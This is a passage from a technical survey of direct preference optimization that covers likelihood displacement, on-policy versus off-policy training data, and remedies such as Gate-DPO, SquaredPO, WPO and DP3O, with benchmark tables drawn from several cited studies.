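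Their single-step theorem covers only the first situation. Under the theorem, a response becomes more likely if it wins a larger share of its comparisons than the policy's implied scores predict. At the start the predicted share is always one half, so a response that beats its rivals 90% of the time gets a push eight times as strong as one that wins 55% of the time, other things being equal. The winning share depends on how good the rivals are, not on how likely the model was to write the response. However, the formula includes only the response's own gradient and leaves out the influence of other pairs, which Kim, Bai and colleagues hold partly responsible for the falling likelihood of chosen responses.

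They also analyze a simplified learner that answers with a number drawn from a normal distribution and scores higher the closer it comes to a target. They compare pairs of ordinary samples with pairs in which one response is the best of many attempts. If the learner's average answer is three standard deviations from the target and one attempt lands near the target, selecting the best attempt increases the curvature of the loss about fivefold, which generally makes optimization easier. When the average is already close to the target, selection reduces the curvature by at least a quarter. Selecting among the learner's own responses helps most when the learner is far from the target but sometimes comes close by chance.

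A test on an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model replaced the chosen responses in a public data set with the best of the model's own samples, as judged by a reward model. The resulting model beat ordinary DPO in 52.7% of comparisons. A second round, with samples from the improved model, raised this to 58.6%. The replacement changed both the quality and the source of the chosen responses, and the second round added training, so the experiment doesn't show that quality alone caused the gain.

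### Likelihood displacement from pairs that are too similar

Likelihood displacement can occur while the loss falls, as long as the rejected response loses more probability than the chosen one. *Common Pitfalls of Margin-based Preference Optimization in Language Model Alignment* attributes this to losses that specify only the difference between the two responses. It adds that the probability of an unsafe rejected response can also rise along with that of the chosen one.

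Whether displacement does harm depends on where the lost probability goes. In the simulation by Song and colleagues, it went to the best response, which was missing from the data. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found cases where the probability went to responses with the opposite meaning. In their simplest example, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" could sharply raise the probability of "Yes".

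This can happen even when all three answers compete in the same context. Suppose a toy model can't adjust each logit separately. It places the answers on a single scale, with "Yes" at +1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −1.5, and can only shift its preference along that scale. "No" is to the right of "Never", so a step that favors "No" over "Never" shifts the preference to the right, which helps "Yes" most. If "No" starts with a probability of 0.6 and the others with 0.2 each, the log probability changes by −0.15 for "No", −0.40 for "Never" and +0.85 for "Yes", in multiples of the step size. The pair's loss falls, but the chosen answer, "No", becomes less likely. If the rejected answer is "Yes" instead, the log probability of "No" rises by 0.6 times the step size.

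More distance between the two responses therefore helps here. Razin and colleagues measure similarity with the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score, which compares the model's internal representations of the two responses, and find that high-scoring pairs contribute most to displacement. Displacement can seriously undermine safety training. When they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the highest-scoring pairs effectively mitigated the problem.

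The distance between the two responses in a pair is separate from how unlikely each one is under the model. Sampling both responses from the current model addresses squeezing, because it avoids rejected responses that are improbable under that model. But it can worsen the displacement caused by similar pairs, since two responses from the same model are often much alike.

### Varying the chosen and rejected responses separately

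If the harm comes mainly from pushing down improbable responses, an off-policy rejected response should do more damage than an off-policy chosen one. *3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment relevant to this prediction. The title refers to three tendencies of DPO: the rejected response's probability drops drastically, training degenerates into suppressing rejected responses, and probability spreads to responses outside the data.

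Yan and colleagues base their theoretical argument on the slope of the loss with respect to each response's raw probability. As the rejected probability approaches zero, the slope with respect to it grows without limit and the slope with respect to the chosen probability vanishes. This is partly an artifact of the choice of variables. Training changes logits, not raw probabilities, and the two slopes always have the same size, $w$, when taken with respect to log probability. Yan and colleagues also derive token-level gradients of similar scale for both responses. Their raw-probability slopes don't establish that the rejected response dominates a training step, so squeezing is the better explanation.

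The first test of the idea used a small network with four prompts and ten possible responses. Responses with an initial probability of 0.12 represented on-policy data, and those with 0.02 represented off-policy data. When both responses in a preference pair were on-policy, the best response reached a probability of about 0.6, and little probability went to responses outside the data.

For the main experiment, Yan and colleagues used Baichuan2 models with 13 and 33 billion parameters and competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset. The 33B model attempted each problem eight times, and GPT-4 picked the best and worst attempts by referring to the reference solution. Filtering left 5,826 pairs. The off-policy chosen responses were the reference solutions, and the off-policy rejected responses came from Qwen1.5-7B, a weaker model. They tested all four combinations on 2,000 MATH problems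 and on SuperCLUE-Math, which they didn't use in training. The table shows the share of answers that received full marks from GPT-4.

| Chosen / rejected response | 13B, MATH | 13B, SuperCLUE | 33B, MATH | 33B, SuperCLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 6.0% | 46.3% | 25.7% | 79.5% |
| Baichuan 33B / Baichuan 33B | 7.9% | 52.8% | 29.9% | 80.2% |
| Reference solution / Baichuan 33B | 4.8% | 47.9% | 29.2% | 72.2% |
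| Baichuan 33B / Qwen | 4.3% | 41.2% | 28.2% | 74.8% |
| Reference solution / Qwen | 3.2% | 39.5% | 28.6% | 80.2% |

(The published averages weight the two tests differently for the two models, so the separate scores are a safer guide.)

The 13B model's results follow the prediction. Replacing only the rejected response did more harm than replacing only the chosen one, and replacing both was worst. But none of these data were strictly on-policy. The 13B model was too weak to produce enough good solutions, so Yan and colleagues reused those of the 33B model. Their perplexity under the 13B model was about 2.5, against more than 5 for the reference solutions and Qwen's answers. The 13B model therefore benefited from data that a stronger related model had generated but that were still fairly likely under the 13B model, which is evidence that likelihood distance matters more than authorship.

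The Baichuan responses really were the 33B model's own, but its results are less clear. All four combinations improved its MATH score, and the differences between them are hardly larger than the sampling error of about one point per score. On SuperCLUE, both mixed combinations hurt performance, but the fully off-policy one matched the fully on-policy one. If distance from the model were all that mattered, replacing both responses should have been at least as harmful as replacing one.

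The changes in probability don't have a simple relationship to performance either. Yan and colleagues attribute the success of on-policy pairs to a slower fall in the rejected response's probability, and that fall was indeed smallest for the Baichuan pairs. But for the 33B model, the rejected response's log probability per token fell by almost the same amount when only the chosen response was off-policy (0.07) as when both were (0.08), while the SuperCLUE scores were 72.2% and 80.2%. For both models, the chosen response lost probability only when both responses were on-policy, and that combination was also the most successful. A small amount of displacement is evidently not a sign of failure, and preventing it altogether may not be a sensible goal.

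The design also doesn't rule out some other explanations. Only the fully on-policy pairs came from a single source. In the other three combinations, the two responses differed in style as well as correctness, so a model could lower its loss by learning to recognize the source. The pair gap also changed across the combinations.

### Remedies

If improbable rejected responses cause squeezing, one solution is to make them more probable before DPO pushes them down. Ren and Sutherland propose first running SFT on both the chosen and the rejected responses, which moves the model closer to the data without changing the data. They found that this improved alignment performance. Mouiche and Bahi had less success with it. On Pythia-410M, the chosen responses' log probability fell by 12.2 with the extra SFT and by 11.9 without it. The rejected responses' log probability fell less with the extra SFT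 on all four models they tested, but the difference was usually modest. On Pythia-410M, it fell by 23.3 instead of 26.4.

Their own remedy, Gate-DPO, weakens the push on a rejected response once it has become improbable. They multiply its log ratio in the DPO loss by a factor

$$g = \sigma\big(50\,(s - 0.10)\big),$$

where $s$ is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities, or one divided by its perplexity. At a perplexity of 5 the factor is 0.99 and training proceeds almost as usual. At 10 it is one half, and at 20 it is 0.08. A second version of the gate uses the response's least likely tokens instead of the average.

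On Pythia-410M, the gate turned a fall of 11.9 in the chosen responses' log probability into a rise of 1.2. The log probability of unrelated responses fell by 1.4 instead of 27.6. The gap between chosen and rejected responses grew by 8.5, compared with 14.5 for plain DPO, so the gate avoids the side effects but separates the responses less. Chosen responses gained probability in all eight combinations of model and data set, but the need for the gate varied greatly. With plain DPO, LLaMA-7B's log probability for chosen responses fell by only 0.06 on the Anthropic data and rose on UltraFeedback, another preference data set.

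The gate also shrinks the implied score difference, which keeps the weight $w$ high for longer, so the chosen response keeps receiving upward pushes. Part of the benefit may come from this rather than from weakening the push. A gate isn't essential, since Cal-DPO, an existing variant that ties the implied scores to fixed targets, raised the chosen responses' log probability by 1.0 without one. The evidence that gating produces better answers is weak. Judges preferred the gated models in 52% to 69% of comparisons, but Mouiche and Bahi used only 30 prompts, too few to establish the smaller advantages.

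Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, change the penalty for drifting from the reference model. Many such penalties have the form

$$D_f = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, f\big(\rho(y)\big).$$

The KL divergence corresponds to $f(t) = t\log t$, which is lowest at $t = 1/e$, or about 0.37. They show that the DPO loss is also a solution to a flawed version of the original problem in which the penalty covers only the responses in the data. If some response outside the data scores at least as well, the best policy for that problem cuts every response in the data, chosen or rejected, to at most 37% of its original probability. A penalty can resist displacement only if $f$ has its minimum at 1 or above, though they don't prove that this condition is sufficient.

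SquaredPO uses $f(t) = (\log t)^2/2$, which has its minimum at $t = 1$. It replaces $\beta$ in the DPO loss with $\beta/\rho_\theta(y)$ for each response. If the chosen response's probability halves, its coefficient doubles, which counteracts a further fall.

Researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on human preferences between summaries of online posts, then measured how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's summaries to the original model's.

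| Passes over the data | DPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

Under DPO, 99.6% of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first pass kept losing it in each of the next three, compared with only 4.2% under SquaredPO. Chosen responses still lost probability on average under SquaredPO, but much less than under DPO. SquaredPO prevented the damage from long training, but its model remained barely better than the original. After one pass, the two methods were also nearly equal on general chat benchmarks. Pipano and colleagues used standard DPO settings and didn't tune them for SquaredPO, so better results may be possible.

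Other remedies act on the same imbalance. Luo and colleagues compute each gradient at a slightly shifted version of the parameters, which discourages sharp changes. On GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B, this raised the probability of chosen responses and kept the most likely responses from becoming even more likely. Yan and colleagues lowered $\beta$ for the rejected response alone, from 0.1 to 0.08. With on-policy pairs, the 33B model's scores rose from 29.9% to 30.1% on MATH and from 80.2% to 81.2% on SuperCLUE. Both gains were within sampling error. Lowering $\beta$ much further worsened results on a poetry task, possibly because training then resembled SFT on the chosen responses.

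## Experiments comparing a model's own responses with those of other models

Coverage theory suggests training a model on responses beyond those it already writes, but lowering the probability of responses that are already improbable has side effects. To see which consideration matters more, researchers have trained copies of the same model on its own responses and on other models' responses. In the 2024 experiments, the model's own responses worked better. Later experiments found that the better source depends on the model and its previous training.

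### The 2024 case for a model's own responses

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, studied when it helps to train on samples from the learner's current policy. In their simplest task, a small learner wrote strings of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100, and each token had a known score. The highest-scoring strings were improbable under the reference model in one version of the task and close to its usual output in the other. The learner sampled strings from its current policy and imitated the best ones. For a fixed total number of samples, many small batches worked better than a few large ones, because by the end of a large batch the learner was training on samples from an outdated policy. These outdated samples did much less harm when the best strings were already likely.

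Language models showed the same pattern when the score depended on length. When the score favored short responses, which were improbable, a model trained with PPO (a standard reinforcement learning algorithm) improved faster on fresher samples. Freshness made little difference when the score favored the average length in the data. Tajwar and colleagues also truncated 95% of the responses in the preference data so that the data no longer resembled what the model wrote, and this increased the advantage of fresh samples. On-policy DPO beat offline DPO on both tasks that rewarded short responses, but not on the average-length task.

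This seems to conflict with the theory that a learner's own samples are least useful when the target is far away. But both kinds of task give partial credit. A slightly shorter response is slightly better, and each token has its own score, so the learner can approach an improbable target in small steps. A mathematics problem that gives credit only for a complete solution may not allow this. The stale samples also came from older versions of the same model, so these tests don't show what happens when a better model writes the responses.

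Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, tried to explain why online training does better. They used a preference model with 11 billion parameters in place of human judges to label the pairs in four public data sets. In the offline condition, a policy with 770 million parameters learned directly from these pairs. In the online condition, a second preference model, the same size as the policy, learned from the same pairs and then judged the policy's fresh samples. Both conditions used Identity Preference Optimization, the relative of DPO mentioned earlier. The online policies generally had higher win rates at the same KL divergence from the starting model, and their best win rates were higher on all four data sets. Both conditions started from the same labels, so the online policies had no extra information about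 preferences.

One possible explanation was coverage, meaning that the online data contained the right responses. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run, shuffled the pairs and trained a new policy on them. In their original order, the pairs would have reproduced the online run exactly. After shuffling, they worked little better than the original offline data on three of the four data sets, but came close to online training on the fourth. A small amount of shuffling did no harm. Coverage alone was evidently not enough, and the responses helped most when the policy trained on them around when it was likely to write them.

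Another possibility was that the offline responses were too poor. To test this, Tang and colleagues drew new pairs from the final online policy, which wrote much better responses, and had the 11-billion-parameter model label them. Offline training on these pairs improved the starting model only slightly. However, both responses in each pair came from the same strong policy, so the pair gap may have been small, and training lowered the probability of responses that were better than anything the learner could write. The experiment shows that good responses aren't sufficient, but it leaves open whether a good chosen response helps.

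The online policies wrote better responses than the offline policies, even though they were worse at ranking responses. Offline policies ranked 60% to 70% of the pairs in the data correctly, while online policies stayed below 50%. Changing the loss or using larger policies didn't remove the gap in response quality, but using data close to the starting model did improve offline training.

### Reversals between models and between rounds

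*Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-Based LM* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared training on a model's own responses with training on those of other models, using several models and two rounds of DPO. The other models' responses came from UltraFeedback, a data set in which various models answered about 64,000 prompts. When training used the model's own responses, the model wrote two to each of the same prompts at the start of the round. PairRM, a judge with 0.4 billion parameters, labeled all the pairs. Each round was a single pass over the data, with the model from the start of that round as the reference.

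The table shows length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 prompts on which GPT-4 Turbo is the judge.

| Responses used in each round | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Outside | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| Own | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Outside, then outside | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Outside, then own | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
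| Own, then outside | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% |
| Own, then own | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.6% |

Llama-3, which had already been through preference training, gained 9.5 points from its own responses in the first round and 3.1 from outside ones. Its own responses also helped more in the second round. Zephyr, a version of Mistral-7B that had only had SFT, gained 5.6 points from its own responses in the first round and 12.7 from outside ones. After that first round on outside responses, its own responses added 12.5 points in the second, while more outside ones added only 3.0. When Zephyr's first round used its own responses, outside ones still helped more in the second, adding 8.5 points versus 5.5. Phi-2, a smaller model (2.7 billion parameters), lost 1.6 points on its own responses and gained 0.2 on outside ones. With so few prompts, differences of a point or two may be noise, and most of Phi-2's results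 fall within that range.

Sun and colleagues propose that preference training has two stages. In the "preference injection" stage, the model rarely produces good responses, so it needs diverse pairs to learn what the judge prefers. In the "preference fine-tuning" stage, it can already produce good responses and benefits more from quality than from diversity. On this account, Phi-2 stayed in the injection stage, Llama-3 was past it from the start, and outside responses moved Zephyr from one stage to the other.

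To check that diversity and quality were responsible, rather than authorship, they also trained Zephyr on pairs of responses from Llama-3. Each pair came from a single model, as in on-policy data. The responses were also good, since GPT-4 Turbo preferred them to UltraFeedback's chosen responses in 59% of comparisons, after adjusting for length. In the first round, training on them raised Zephyr's score by 5.4 points, almost exactly as much as training on its own responses did and less than half as much as training on UltraFeedback. Neither authorship nor higher quality made much difference in that round.

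Something else about UltraFeedback must have helped, but it isn't clear that diversity was the reason. Sun and colleagues measure diversity as the average difference in log probability between the chosen and the rejected response, and find that it fluctuates more for UltraFeedback during training. Since the difference can be positive or negative, the average could be zero even if the responses in each pair were very different. Pairs from different models probably also have a wider pair gap, which could explain the result without diversity. Zephyr's answers also became more than twice as long after the round on UltraFeedback, so it may have learned to write fuller answers.

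In the second round, after UltraFeedback, training on Llama-3's responses raised Zephyr's length-adjusted win rate by 8.6 points, while training on its own responses raised it by 12.5. Llama-3 was still slightly better than Zephyr on AlpacaEval, so response quality probably doesn't explain the difference. Likelihood distance might explain it, but the evidence is weak because the two win rates are nearly equal without the length adjustment, at 37.0% and 36.9%.

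### A boundary test that measures quality

Sun and colleagues also propose a test for choosing which source to use next. For each of 2,000 prompts, PairRM compares two of the model's responses with two from the outside data set, in all four pairings. If the model's own responses win more than half of the comparisons, the model counts as being in the fine-tuning stage and should train on its own responses. (The published scoring formula swaps the two counts, but the reported scores fit this reading.) The test takes only about 3% as much computation as one pass over the training data.

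Its derivation starts from an ideal distribution $\pi_G$ that matches the judge's preferences:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(\log \pi_G(y_1\mid x) - \log \pi_G(y_2\mid x)\big).$$

A source approximates $\pi_G$ well if it gives higher probability to the responses the judge prefers. Checking this directly would require the probabilities of all four responses under both sources. Sun and colleagues avoid this by assuming each source always gives its own responses a higher probability than the other source's. A source's probabilities then match the judge's preference exactly when its own response wins, so they only need to count wins.

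The test measures whose responses the judge prefers, which is a form of quality distance, and ignores likelihood distance. Even responses to which the model assigns extremely low probability would be recommended as long as the judge liked them.

With DPO, the test picked the better source in 14 of 15 cases, including those for two further models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a rule that ignores the test and chooses a model's own responses only for Llama-3 would also be right 14 times. Phi-2, Qwen and Pythia also never scored above 10%, and the choice of source usually made little difference to their scores. The evidence that the better source changes as a model is trained depends on Zephyr's results after its round on outside responses, although the same reversal occurred with SLiC-HF, an alternative to DPO.

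The test failed for Zephyr after a first round of training on its own responses. Zephyr's responses won 58% of comparisons, but training on outside responses gave the larger gain. Sun and colleagues point out that Zephyr's responses were still of lower quality, since they won only 46% of length-adjusted comparisons with UltraFeedback's chosen responses when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge. The test's result can therefore depend on the judge and on which outside responses are used. The test failed by a wider margin when Llama-3 was trained with SLiC-HF. After a round on outside responses, Llama-3's own responses won 66% of comparisons, but training on its own responses cut its AlpacaEval score from 28.9% to 12.7%.

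All these results depend on PairRM's labels and a single benchmark, AlpacaEval. A model might appear to have passed the boundary because it had learned PairRM's preferences, and AlpacaEval can't show whether the same source would be better for mathematics or safety.

### Responses from a much larger model

In *InCo-DPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) compared a model's own responses with those of a stronger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. For each prompt, they sampled five responses from either the model in training or Qwen, and a reward model picked the best and the worst. Both responses in each pair therefore came from the same model, which makes this comparison cleaner than one between UltraFeedback and a model's own samples.

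Qwen's responses were clearly better training data than the model's own for a version of Mistral-7B that had only had SFT, but not for models with more extensive post-training. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 46.9% on AlpacaEval after training on Qwen's responses and 48.1% after training on its own. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, the scores were nearly equal, at 35.1% and 35.2%. Gemma-2-9B-it did better after training on its own responses, both on AlpacaEval (68.4% to 65.8%) and on Arena-Hard (56.8% to 54.6%). The reward model gave Qwen's responses higher average scores than either model's own, so choosing the source by judges' preferences would probably have led to the wrong choice.

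Wang and colleagues argue that distant responses do less harm to a model with little post-training. The gap in quality between Qwen and such a model is also larger, which could produce the same result even if the harm were equal.

The Mistral result also complicates the idea that an early-stage model needs diverse pairs. Zephyr is also a Mistral-7B model with SFT, but it gained no more from Llama-3-8B's responses than from its own. Qwen is much larger than Llama-3-8B, and picking the best and worst of five responses gives a wider gap within each pair than taking two samples. Either difference could make pairs from a single outside model useful at this stage.

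Results also depend on which outside model supplies the responses. When Wang and colleagues trained Gemma on the same prompts with responses from three models of 70 to 72 billion parameters, its AlpacaEval scores were 65.9% with Llama-3.3, 65.8% with Qwen and 57.2% with Athene. These scores were 2.5 to 11.2 points lower than when Gemma was trained on its own responses. On a different set of prompts, training on Qwen's responses produced a score within 0.3 points of training on Gemma's own.

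Quality, style, diversity and likelihood all vary with the model that wrote the responses. If a model learns less from Athene's responses, the cause might be improbable wording, a style that the benchmark's judge scores poorly, or chosen and rejected responses that differ in unhelpful ways. Comparing whole sources can help a developer choose a dataset, but it can't show which property caused the result.

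### Moving outside responses closer to the model

Wang and colleagues came closer to separating quality from likelihood by changing how they used Qwen to produce the data. In their main method, InCo-DPO, Qwen wrote the first two to eight tokens of a response and the model in training completed it. In one case, the model declined a prompt's request to describe a specific event, but described one in detail when the response opened with "A few years ago". In a second method, the model rewrote Qwen's complete answer in its own words.

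To measure how typical a response is of the model, they used a consistency weight:

$$w(x,y) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t \log \frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\sum_v \pi(v\mid x,y_{<t})^2}\right).$$

The numerator is the probability of the token in the response, given the prompt and the preceding tokens. The denominator is the average probability of a token the model samples at that point, so the formula doesn't penalize a response for passages where every continuation is uncertain. If four continuations have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, the denominator is 0.54. The ratio is then 1.30 for the most likely continuation and 0.02 for the least likely. The weight is the geometric mean of these ratios over the response, and is usually above 0.9 for a model's own responses.

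The results for Gemma with ordinary DPO were as follows.

| Author of the responses | Average reward | Consistency weight | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.147 | 0.91 | 68.4% | 56.8% |
| Qwen | 0.151 | 0.54 | 65.8% | 54.6% |
| Gemma, rewriting Qwen's answer | 0.151 | 0.68 | 68.4% | 56.9% |
| Gemma, after Qwen's first tokens | 0.150 | 0.90 | 71.9% | 60.8% |

Across the last three rows, the responses become more typical of Gemma and both benchmark scores rise, while the average reward stays almost constant. The first and last rows differ little in likelihood but more in reward, and the row with the higher reward has higher scores. These two comparisons are some of the best evidence that likelihood distance and quality distance have separate effects.

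The comparison isn't perfectly controlled. Wang and colleagues searched for good settings for InCo-DPO but used recommended ones for training on Gemma's own responses. They also sampled at a lower temperature for InCo-DPO, which makes output less random. InCo-DPO scored 70.6% on AlpacaEval at the temperature they used for Gemma's own responses, so the lower temperature doesn't account for its whole advantage.

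The best AlpacaEval scores came with Qwen openings of two to ten tokens. Beyond about ten tokens, reward rose only modestly and eventually fell, while the consistency weight kept declining.

A developer can also leave the responses unchanged and give improbable ones less influence. Weighted preference optimization (WPO) multiplies the DPO loss for each pair by the consistency weights of its responses, so unlike ordinary DPO, it gives pairs with improbable responses less weight from the first step.

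On Gemma, switching from DPO to WPO raised the AlpacaEval score from 68.4% to 75.7% for the rewritten responses and from 71.9% to 73.1% for those that began with Qwen's tokens. The gain was larger for the less typical responses, as expected if WPO corrects for likelihood distance. On Arena-Hard, the gains were 4.1 and 2.9 points, respectively.

WPO failed badly on Llama-3, however. When trained with WPO on the responses that began with Qwen's tokens, Llama-3 scored 37.4% on AlpacaEval, compared with 50.6% when trained with DPO on the same kind of data. When trained with WPO on four of its own responses and one from Qwen per prompt, it scored 16.4% on Arena-Hard, down from 21.2% before any of this training. Wang and colleagues suspect that WPO made Llama-3 forget earlier abilities, but they didn't test this. Reweighting can make other models' responses more useful, but it doesn't reliably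 correct for their distance from the learner's own.

### How often to refresh a model's own responses

Lanchantin and colleagues tested semi-online DPO, which periodically refreshes the training responses, on mathematics. The learner writes all the responses, but their age varies. They also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on open-ended requests from real users, with a reward model judging the responses.

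| Updates between refreshes | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.3% | 27.8% |
| Never refreshed | 53.2% | 38.2% |
| 10 | 81.6% | 43.0% |
| 5 | 78.7% | 49.8% |
| 1 | 83.1% | 50.4% |

On AlpacaEval, judged by GPT-4 Turbo, refreshing the model's responses every ten updates was almost as good as refreshing them at every update. On Arena-Hard, judged by GPT-4o, it was seven points worse, but the difference disappeared when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge. A lag of 100 updates was harmless in mathematics but made training on these requests too unstable to use with the chosen settings, so no single limit on the age of responses fits every case.

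The 30-point AlpacaEval gap between refreshing responses at every update and never refreshing them is far larger than any difference between Qwen's responses and a model's own in InCo-DPO. Repetition may have contributed to this gap as much as the growing distance between the model and its old responses. The experiment used 1,000 prompts and ran for up to 1,500 updates, enough for about 47 passes over the data. Without a refresh, the model trained on the same responses on every pass, whereas the online model trained on new ones.

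Fresh responses did not guarantee stable training either. DPO runs often diverged suddenly until Lanchantin and colleagues changed a setting in the optimizer. When the reference model was kept fixed in online mathematics training, response length collapsed and accuracy was lower. Responses to open-ended requests tended to grow longer instead, because the reward model gave longer responses higher scores.

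### Preference distillation and the role of the judge

Unlike offline DPO, iterative and online training usually use a separate model to judge the new responses. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, tested how much of the advantage over offline DPO comes from this judge.

Zhang and colleagues trained a judge and a DPO policy from the same starting model on the same preference data. The judge estimated the true preference probabilities more accurately than the policy and was better at picking the best and worst of up to 16 responses. This supports the explanation in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that judging responses is easier to learn than writing them. Overfitting may be part of the reason. When the researchers flipped preference labels at random, the policy could memorize the meaningless labels,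 while the judge stayed at chance.

Their method, DP3O, passes the judge's knowledge to the policy without generating any new responses. Ordinary DPO treats the chosen response as certain to win. DP3O replaces that certainty with a target probability

$$q = \alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\hat p,$$

where $\hat p$ is the judge's estimate that the chosen response wins and $\alpha$ sets how much to trust the original label. If $\hat p$ is 0.7 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the target is 0.85. The weight on the gradient changes from $\beta[1-\sigma(m)]$ to $\beta[q-\sigma(m)]$, with $m$ again the implied score difference. Once the policy's implied probability reaches 0.85, the push stops, and if the policy goes further, the push reverses. Under ordinary DPO it only fades.

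On Pythia-2.8B, Zhang and colleagues averaged the win rates against the starting model and against the chosen responses in the data.

| Method | Average win rate | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 63.3% | 0.9 hours |
| DP3O | 68.0% | 1.6 hours |
| Iterative DPO, three rounds | 72.7% | 2.7 hours |

DP3O closed half the gap between offline and iterative DPO using the same responses as offline DPO, so closing that half doesn't require responses closer to the model. The other half may come from fresh responses, though iterative DPO also used the judge differently, to select the best and worst of several candidates. Iterative DPO still scored nearly five points higher than DP3O, although Zhang and colleagues call the two methods comparable.

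Iterative DPO's advantage also depended on accurate labels. When 30% of the labels in the original data were wrong, DP3O scored 59.6% and iterative DPO 54.4%. With 45% wrong, offline DPO scored 37.6% and DP3O 39.9%, while the iterative model fell from 19.3% after its first round to 11.3% after its third. The judge had learned from the bad labels, and each round trained the policy on more of the judge's mistakes.

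## Experiments varying how good the responses are and how far apart

Other researchers have kept the learner fixed and varied the quality of the responses in steps. They found that a model can learn from chosen responses worse than its own, as long as the rejected responses are even worse. They disagree about how much improving the chosen response helps.

### Learning from two weak responses

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on UltraFeedback after removing every response by a model that a public ranking placed near or above it. SFT on the chosen responses lowered its average over eight benchmarks from 57.8 to 54.0, as one would expect from imitating weaker models. DPO on the same responses, paired with worse ones, raised the average from 57.8 to 59.0. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, SFT lowered the average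 from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO raised it from 63.9 to 64.5.

The proposed explanation, the delta learning hypothesis, is that the difference in quality between the chosen and rejected responses can be enough to improve a model. Preference training can raise the model above the chosen response's quality even when that response is no better than what the model already writes and SFT on it has no effect or does harm.

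One experiment measured quality by counting bold section headings, with more headings defined as better. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 on average when asked to include bold sections. It also wrote the training responses, for which it was told to use an exact number of headings.

| Training | Headings in chosen response | Headings in rejected response | Average headings afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
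| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| SFT | 9 | – | 24.6 |
| SFT | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 | – | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

The model already wrote more than three headings per response, and SFT on responses with three lowered the count. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings over two raised it to 81. Reversing the pairs had the opposite effect, and pairs with equal numbers of headings had almost no effect, so the change came from the gap within each pair rather than from DPO itself.

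The 81 headings are also a failure. In a sample that Geng and colleagues print, the trained model bolds almost every word, which makes the answer close to unreadable. The model can learn from the pairs that three headings are better than two, but not how many are too many. This matters a lot for length, formatting or caution, where more is better only up to a point, but little for qualities such as correctness, which can hardly be overdone. SFT on nine headings also produced more headings than its examples had, though by a far smaller margin.

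Another experiment, on a broader kind of quality, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own responses to those of the 3B model on 50,000 prompts. The model had written all the chosen responses itself, so none could be better than what it already produced. Its average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3, compared with 62.7 after SFT on the same responses and 63.2 after DPO on reversed pairs. The gain is small but in the predicted direction.

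### Training an 8B model on pairs from smaller models

The full-scale test started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the version of Tülu 3 before preference training. Tülu 3's developers had collected responses from models as large as 72 billion parameters and used GPT-4o to score them. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but took every chosen response from one small model and every rejected response from the next size down in the same family. They used no judge. The scores below are averages over eleven benchmarks.

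| Preference data | Chosen model's own score | Learner's score after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | – | 63.0 |

The best small-model pairs did as well as the original ones, even though GPT-4o rated their chosen responses at 3.98 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.44 for the originals. The same recipe matched the original data on another model, OLMo-2-7B-SFT (55.0 to 54.8). It also worked with SimPO, a relative of DPO.

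Qwen 2.5 3B is weaker than the learner on average, but not at every skill. It scored 63.1% on MATH, twice the learner's 31.2%, so the learner's rise to 42.6% could be ordinary learning from a stronger model. IFEval, a test of following instructions, provides better evidence for the hypothesis, because training raised the learner from 71.3% to 78.6% although Qwen 2.5 3B scored only 64.0%. On AlpacaEval, the learner rose from 12.2% to 36.1%, twice the chosen model's 17.8%. Even the 1.5B model's responses raised the learner's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 76.0% to 79.8%, although the 1.5B model scored only 66.2%.

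Always labelling the larger model's response as better must mislabel some pairs. GPT-4o's labels matched this rule on 80.5% of pairs, and training on GPT-4o's labels instead gave a similar average of 62.9. Labels in widely used data sets seem no more accurate, though this comparison relies on different judges. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, checked five open DPO data sets with a reward model. In four of them, the reward model's ranking matched the labelled order for only 70% to 80% of pairs.

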